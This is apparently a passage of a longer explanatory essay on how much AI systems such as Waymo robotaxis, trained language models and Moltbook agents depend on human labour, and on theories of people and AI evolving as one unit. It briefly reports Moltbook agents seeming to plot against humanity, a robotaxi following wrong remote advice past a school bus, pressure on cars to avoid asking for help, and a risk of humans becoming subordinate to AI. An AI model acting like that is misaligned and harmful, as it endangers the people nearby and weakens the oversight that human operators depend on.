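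*Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from Mindell's book, describes Jason, an undersea robot he worked on. A cable connected Jason to a ship, where a pilot, an engineer, a navigator and a data logger sat in a control van with a chief scientist who directed the dive. The van had room for another ten or twenty people. Even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship calculated the adjustments. Mindell thought Jason was less like a robot than like a telescope that people looked through.

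Jason shows how much the word "robot" can hide, but it had too little autonomy to be much evidence about whether autonomy is possible. Mindell's better evidence comes from projects that aimed for full autonomy and retreated. For decades engineers expected undersea vehicles to become fully automatic, but according to MIT News' *Robots and us*, he found that they work better with even a little human communication. He told Robohub, in *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), that the US Air Force had first imagined its Predator drones flying without any human help, but ended up needing hundreds of people to operate them.

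Mindell told MIT News that he was arguing from forty years of examples and not "from first principles", so later examples can count against his argument. We can now check his prediction that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. He called Google's version of autonomy "more brittle" and "less functional" than automation designed around people, and he doubted that the public would let a big, opaque company do the driving.

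Google's project became Waymo. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported in October that the company had roughly 4,000 driverless cars and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week. Mindell may still be right if success means the number of cars on the road, since far more people own cars that only assist the driver. But the technical and social obstacles he described have not stopped Waymo from running a large service. His remaining defence is that Waymo still has people in the network, so it matters how many there are and what they do.

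### How much help a driverless car gets

In ambiguous situations, a Waymo car can request information from a remote assistant and then use or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. In 2023 the rival company Cruise had one for every 15 to 20, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress.

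Human Progress also takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human help. To check this, we need to know how long each request takes, which we can estimate from Cruise's figures. Its chief executive said in 2023 that people were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, and the company later said that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, as Gizmodo reported. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, they had three or four sessions an hour, each lasting about 20 to 50 seconds.

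Seventy Waymo assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. In February the company was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants could have spent at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on the average ride. That is far too little time for them to have been secretly driving the cars or routinely stepping in for long periods, but they could still have helped often. If each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered one for roughly every three miles of the four million that the cars drove each week.

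Waymo could show how much its cars rely on people by publishing how often the cars request remote help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote assistants intervened. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The kind of help also varies. Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving on the road. Some of its American staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but they had done this only in training (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* describes the letter). Tesla told him that its operators could take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the company's cars seemed to be operating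 fully autonomously, but operators may still have been able to take over remotely.

People don't always make the system safer. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

Average figures also don't show the days when many cars need help at once. Waymo says its assistants had to give cars context during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). When hail hit Beijing that September, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over by themselves. A remote assistant, Yu Fei, then spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers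 still inside, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. If a thousand cars need help at the same moment and 70 assistants spend two minutes on each, the last car waits nearly half an hour. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* warns that cars stuck like this could block emergency vehicles, so operators need a way to add staff quickly.

Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty at all hours takes nearly 300 employees working forty hours a week. Waymo also needs people at its depots to vacuum the cars and plug them in. Reist's *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026) is an interview with one of these depot workers. Mindell is right that automation moved the labour instead of abolishing it, but having one assistant for 43 cars is still very different from having a driver in each.

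### People whose work comes before the machine runs

For language models, people do much of the work in advance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes, for example, how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly.

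The second model did much the same job as a fitness function, except that people showed what they wanted through examples instead of writing a rule. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger.

Some of this work is grim. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. Guest (2025) argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that chatbots obscure this kind of labour especially well. Unlike a person sawing wood, who knows who is doing the work, someone typing a question into a chatbot sees no one else involved.

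Waymo's cars can get stuck at a junction without their assistants, but a trained model doesn't need these workers to keep running. If every contractor who ranked its answers quit after training, the model would go on answering as before, though its answers would become outdated as the world changed.

### How the people drop out of the description

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology, offers an explanation for why people overlook so much of this work. Her paper *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023) asks how AI came to be treated as a thing, even by people who argue fiercely about it. In a passage that Downes quotes, she suggests reading "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets. The label covers a loose family of techniques, but once investors, politicians and critics all speak of AI as if it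 were one object, it becomes easier to attract money for more of the same techniques. She calls this a "strategic vagueness" that serves AI's promoters, because the public has to guess what the word refers to.

The sentence "AI now drives taxis" describes cameras, maps, software, seventy remote assistants and the depot staff as a single driver. The word "agent" can also mislead. To an engineer it can mean a program that carries out a task over several steps, but in ordinary speech it suggests someone with purposes of their own. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that many AI terms carry both a narrow technical meaning and a human one at once, in an abstract that appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026).

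Suchman's criticism of treating AI as a single thing also applies to some people on her own side, who claim that people are always part of AI. If AI is many different arrangements of software and people, people may do most of the work in one and very little in another.

### Who should get the credit?

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was supposed to have AI agents post while people only watched. Some posts attracted worldwide attention because agents seemed to be founding religions or plotting against humanity. The security company Wiz then found an exposed database that listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per person. That ratio doesn't show what share of the posts people steered, since an owner might have dictated every post or none.

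Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human influence. The software behind the agents woke them at regular intervals, and a person giving instructions would make their posts less evenly spaced. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Four gaps of four hours each give zero. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours but give 1.3.

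Li traced six episodes that spread widely and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly, one with an account whose pattern was mixed, and two with accounts that had too few posts to judge. This is good evidence against the most dramatic stories about Moltbook, though timing is an imperfect guide. An owner could have told an agent that posts regularly to talk about religion, and a technical fault could make an autonomous agent post irregularly.

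The dispute over an Anthropic discovery in biology is harder to resolve. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, replied that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

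Anthropic's answer deals with copying but not with guidance. The agents' total of almost 20,000 hours doesn't show how much people guided them. A biologist might have spent ten minutes choosing the right databases and describing what an interesting result would look like, and that could have mattered more than any of the agents' hours. To judge this, an outsider would need the instructions the agents received and a record of who picked this result from everything the agents found. Both sides also have something to gain, since Anthropic sells Claude and the Copenhagen researchers want recognition for finding the system first.

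In another case, the people involved gave most of the credit to an AI. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect every point in a network as cheaply as possible, for example by choosing which roads to lay cable along so that every town is linked. Their method uses no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify, according to a November post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

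This testimony is more convincing than a company's statement about its own product, because researchers usually gain by claiming ideas as their own. People were still part of the system in Johnson and Verdicchio's sense, since they had identified the problem as important long before and three of them checked the answer. But their involvement doesn't change the fact that the main ideas, which most people would consider the hard part, came from the machine.

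### What "always" means

Johnson and Verdicchio write that "humans are always part of the system". One of their reasons is that a robot's goal comes either from a human programmer or from another machine, which a human or another machine designed, and so on back to some person's choice. *AI Anxiety* adds that these human decisions must have been part of the process at some point, however distant they become.

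If any human contribution at any time rules out autonomy, no machine descended from ours could ever be autonomous. Machines could keep themselves going for a million years after the last person died and still not count as autonomous, because someone once wrote the first program. No evidence could show that such a machine was autonomous by this standard, so the standard can't help us predict what machines will do. It would also disqualify every human being, since other people fed each of us and taught us to speak. Johnson and Verdicchio regard human adults as autonomous, in a fuller sense connected with freedom and morality, so having been made and taught by others cannot be what makes a machine dependent.

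Guest also concludes that people are always involved, but for a different reason. She defines AI as a relationship between technology and people in which an artefact seems to do some of their mental work. By this definition, all AI involves human cognition "no matter what", and even an abacus or an alarm clock can be AI. The definition is useful because it directs attention to whether a tool improves people's skills or erodes them, which is why schools stop children from using calculators before they can add. But when Guest compares a calculator with an adult who already knows arithmetic, she lists the human in the loop as "none". Her definition guarantees that a person is part of the relationship, but it doesn't require anyone to step in while the machine is working.

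An empirical version of the claim, which could turn out to be false, is that the machine would soon stop or go wrong if certain people stopped work today. A machine may no longer need the people who made it. InstructGPT could do without the contractors who trained it, but Jason could do nothing without the crew in the van.

Waymo's cars fall somewhere between the two, and how long they would keep running depends on which people leave. Without remote assistants, a car would drive normally until it met something it couldn't handle, then have to stop. Without depot staff, most of the fleet would probably have flat batteries within a day or two. Without programmers, the cars might run for months before a change in the roads or a newly discovered security flaw took them out of service. These times are guesses, but Waymo could measure at least some of them.

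### Measuring how much a machine depends on people

One useful measure is the number of interventions per hour. Rates are comparable only for the same task in similar conditions, since a car circling an empty car park needs no help. The length and importance of each intervention matter too. One sentence telling a thousand agents what to look for may shape their work more than a hundred later corrections. Publishing the rate can also do harm. Koopman warns that if companies are under pressure to keep requests for help down, their cars may keep driving when it would be safer to ask.

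The number of people per machine is easier to find out and harder to manipulate, provided everyone counts the same people. Waymo has one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, but employs closer to one for every ten, and the ratio of people to cars would be higher still if it included cleaners, mechanics and engineers. The trend may be more informative than any single figure. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, it would need about 470 assistants on duty. If it still had only 70 on duty, each would cover 286 cars.

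Time to failure without people comes closest to what Lanier was arguing about. The test is to withdraw one group of workers and record how long the system keeps doing its job correctly, since a system can keep running while its results are wrong, like the payroll program with an outdated tax rate. A taxi company could run this test in a simulation or on a closed track to avoid endangering passengers. Unplanned interruptions, such as a lost connection to the remote assistants, also provide some evidence.

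Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), would object to part of this. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social situations, rather than a property that a model has more or less of. They suspect that companies like to describe their products as agents partly because it can shift the blame when something goes wrong. They may well be right about how people come to treat a chatbot as an agent, but people's attitudes to a robotaxi don't affect how many times an hour it needs help, which can be counted without deciding whether the car is an agent. Publishing that number would also make it harder for a company to shift blame by calling its product an agent.

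Lanier's claim is about who does the adapting, which none of these three measures shows directly. A robotaxi could go a month without calling anyone and still depend on engineers for every improvement to its driving. To test the claim, a company would have to record, for each change that kept the service working, such as an update for a new kind of road sign, whether a person or a machine noticed the problem, wrote the change and approved it. In the spanning tree paper, the machine supplied the main ideas and people did the checking. A similar record for a fleet of robotaxis might show that people still do nearly all the adapting, or that they mostly approve what machines propose.

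## People and machines as one evolving unit

Several writers think people and machines evolve together. They disagree both with those who expect machines to evolve alone and with those who credit people with all the adapting, because both groups treat people and machines as separate. A company has to make the same separation to record whether a person or a machine made each change to a robotaxi.

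### Clover and bees

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin, proposed that machines descend from earlier machines, as watches do from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press. He thought that "subservience to the use of man" did for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, because people build more of the machines that serve them well.

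Machines adapt to people at first, but Butler expected people to end up adapting to machines. Machines already needed people to fuel, repair and build them, and more people took up this work every day, much like the staff of Lanier's helpdesks. Butler thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Boudry and Friederich later also used the comparison with domestication, but with people as the breeders.

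Butler closed by urging readers to destroy every machine, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that two years later he described machines as additional human limbs and wrote, "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship." He had gone from treating machines as separate from people to treating them as part of people.

Butler made his best argument in a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that had destroyed its machines because of a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise's author considers the objection that machines have no reproductive system, since people make them. He answers that red clover can't reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system: "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover." Butler also argued that not every machine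 has to be fertile, since most ants and bees never breed, and suggested that some machines might produce the others.

Butler was right that needing help to reproduce doesn't prevent something from evolving. Lewontin's conditions don't require a thing to copy itself, and Spiegelman's RNA evolved with an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. But a bee does much less for clover than a programmer does for software. The bee moves pollen and selects a little by preferring some flowers, but the new variants come from the clover's own genes. A programmer usually writes the variants too, and so is more like a plant breeder than a bee.

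### Lee's technospecies

Edward A. Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offers a modern version of Butler's idea. In 2017, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that software comes from "top-down intelligent design", using the example of an elevator controller whose engineer has planned for every contingency. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Lee agrees about elevator controllers but not about Wikipedia or a bank's systems, which grew over decades out of older parts and many failures.

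Lee treats a running program, or a set of programs running together, as an individual. Most individuals are short-lived and stay on one machine, but Wikipedia has lasted for years and doesn't depend on particular hardware. A species, or "technospecies", is a collection of programs that can "interbreed", as JavaScript programs do when someone combines downloaded modules into a new program. Unlike Lehman, Lee uses "evolution" to mean change in whole populations of programs, along with the culture of the people who write and use them.

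People supply the electricity that software runs on, and they repair and copy it. Successful software earns them money, some of which pays for more software. In *Top Down Intelligent Design*, a longer version of the essay from Plato and the Nerd, Lee adds that programs compete for human attention. Microsoft, for example, gave Internet Explorer away with Windows to eliminate rival browsers.

Lee also borrows the French philosopher Alain's example of Breton fishing boats. Builders copied existing boats, but a badly made boat sank after a voyage or two and nobody copied it, so the sea in effect selected the design. The example shows that people can build every boat without deciding how the design will change over generations. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Snapchat as the sea shaped the boats. The Snapchat example is weaker evidence against Lanier, because teenagers are people,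 even if few of them meant to design anything.

Wikipedia is a poor example of Lee's theory. When programmers improve it, they change a single individual, which is evolution in Lehman's sense. JavaScript modules fit the theory better, since programmers copy a popular module into many programs and variants of the module compete for programmers' attention. But the modules mix so freely that any program's parents are hard to trace and species are hard to tell apart.

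In Lee's account, people and machines both adapt. Software changes to suit its users, while programmers learn to think in the languages and libraries they have inherited, and whole occupations disappear. On this view, Lanier's helpdesks would be the human half of a partnership. Johnson and Verdicchio also include people in the system, but they put people in charge of it. Lee instead asks whether programmers are "just cogs" in an evolution that has no goal except reproduction.

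### How two organisms became one

Species can adapt to each other for millions of years and remain separate, as bees and clover have. Biologists call it a major transition in individuality when things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual, and natural selection acts on the whole. Genes joined to form chromosomes, cells to form animals, and insects to form colonies. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory in 1995, and *Evolvable AI*, which Szathmáry co-wrote, also refers to a major transition.

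The usual example is the complex cell that makes up animals and plants. It began as an association between two simpler microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, perhaps with other bacteria (*A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* reviews the evidence). The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy but have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. When a cell divides, both daughters receive mitochondria, so the partners now succeed or fail together.

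Two unrelated microbes reproduce separately at first, and nothing guarantees that a successful pair will lead to similar pairs. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, thinks that outside conditions can supply the missing inheritance. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with two strains of one bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of the two, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using a sample of about a hundred cells for each new community.

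When the researchers chose the surviving communities at random, the green strain grew faster and had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixtures survived. The strains had started with no way of cooperating, but a rule about which communities to copy was enough to make selection act on the pair. The researchers had to keep enforcing the rule, but mathematical models suggest the partners would eventually evolve ways to keep the balance themselves.

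### An AI for every child

Rainey thinks a law could do for people and AI what the researchers did for the bacteria. It would require everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of their own devices onto their children's. Children would then inherit an AI along with their genes, and selection could favour some combinations of the two over others. The AI wouldn't have to enter anyone's genes or copy itself for this to happen.

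Rainey acknowledges that parents can also hand down a hammer. He replies that a hammer barely responds to its owner, whereas an AI learns from its user and influences what the user does next. People and AI could therefore come to depend on each other much faster.

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, proposed a looser arrangement in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their introduction, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they imagine an AI spread throughout society that does not replicate but learns from people and shapes them in turn. People would reproduce and provide energy, and the AI would be the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

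The institute calls the idea speculative but lists some early signs. AI already influences whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they can access. People train AI, which then changes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. But railways also changed whom people married and where they worked without becoming part of a new organism, so this kind of influence is not enough to show that people and AI are becoming one evolving unit.

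A single worldwide AI would also have no rivals, so selection, which needs a population, couldn't act on it. Bownds takes the proposal to mean that cultures, each combined with its own AI, would compete. *Human societal development* recounts that some scientists have suggested since the mid-1990s that human society is becoming an individual. But in 2023 Rainey gave a good reason to doubt this. Societies don't produce offspring societies as beehives produce new colonies, so when one society replaces another, it is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones. Giving each society an AI doesn't solve this problem.

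### What an inherited AI would require

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a stricter standard for what would count as a transition. The ancestor of mitochondria came from outside the host lineage, whereas people made AI themselves. He calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage produces a new component from within and then passes it on as part of a new individual.

A species can make something useful and keep it for generations without forming one evolving unit with it. Beavers have to rebuild their dams, and a beaver and its dam don't reproduce as a unit. Language comes closer, because every child acquires one, but Rainey argued in an earlier draft that it has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. Something made within a lineage can acquire evolutionary interests of its own. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils began as one animal's own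 cells and now spreads between animals as a separate evolving lineage, but it hasn't joined with its hosts to form a new individual.

For an AI to do that, the combination of person and AI must meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit. The combinations must vary, and they do to some extent, because people use different assistants with different memories and settings, although millions of people share the same underlying model.

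To evolve as one unit, a person with an AI must also give rise to another person whose AI descends from the first person's AI. Today's AI clearly fails this condition, because children get their assistants from companies, which retrain and replace models on schedules unrelated to when people have children. Rainey himself classes current language models as systems that persist and accumulate changes without reproducing.

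Heredity requires a child's AI to resemble the parents' AI more than a stranger's. Rainey notes that hand-me-down phones and family subscriptions create a little of this resemblance. But if everyone uses the same model, a child's AI is as similar to a stranger's as to the parents', so selection has no inherited differences to act on.

Rapid progress in AI makes inheritance even harder. Suppose a family replaces its AI every two years, and each replacement keeps 80% of what made the old one distinctive. After thirteen replacements over 26 years, roughly a human generation, about 5% would remain (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05). A law like the one Rainey imagines would have to preserve the family's data through every replacement.

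The inherited differences must also affect how many children people have. AI could have this effect by influencing people's choice of partners. But to show selection, researchers would have to find that families with one kind of AI had more children because of it, and that their children inherited that kind.

Today's AI therefore meets one condition in part and falls well short on the others. Rainey doesn't claim otherwise. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his paper sets out how to recognize a transition but doesn't predict one.

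Businesses may be a better candidate than families. They already vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that a firm could put its routines, knowledge and training methods into an AI. Someone could then copy the AI to a new place, where it would recruit staff and recreate the firm. Such a firm might have descendants within months, so progress in AI would erase much less between generations. Franchise chains already do something similar with handbooks, though head office decides where to open branches and so acts as a breeder. In Rainey's version, the firm would choose, train and keep employees according to how well they followed the AI's routines, so the people would be adapting to the machine.

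### Who depends on whom

AI still depends on people much more than people depend on it, since people managed without it until very recently. Rainey acknowledges this imbalance and expects selection on the combination of people and AI to make people dependent too. In his scheme, that selection starts only after law or custom has made people pass their AI on, so their growing reliance on AI today is not a sign that selection has begun.

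Even complete mutual dependence would not make people and machines one individual. Modern wheat needs farmers to sow it, and many people would go hungry without wheat, but the two reproduce separately. When Lee asks what would happen to humanity if computerized banking suddenly failed, he shows that people depend on software as they depend on wheat. Evolving as a unit would not give people and AI a shared mind either. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a shared mind would require additional organization.

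If people and AI did become one individual, people might not control it, even though they invented AI. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply energy. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried, saying in the institute's 2025 release that such a change would not be "necessarily threatening", since many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organization. But a stable whole can still be bad for its parts, which in this case would include people.

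Unlike the microbes, people can still decide whether anyone inherits an AI. A parliament that could order parents to pass their AIs on to their children could also forbid it. In 2023 Rainey was more worried that a state or a religious group would tamper with the algorithms as they passed from parent to child, to steer behaviour towards its own goals. Children would then adapt more to whoever controlled the AI than to the AI itself.
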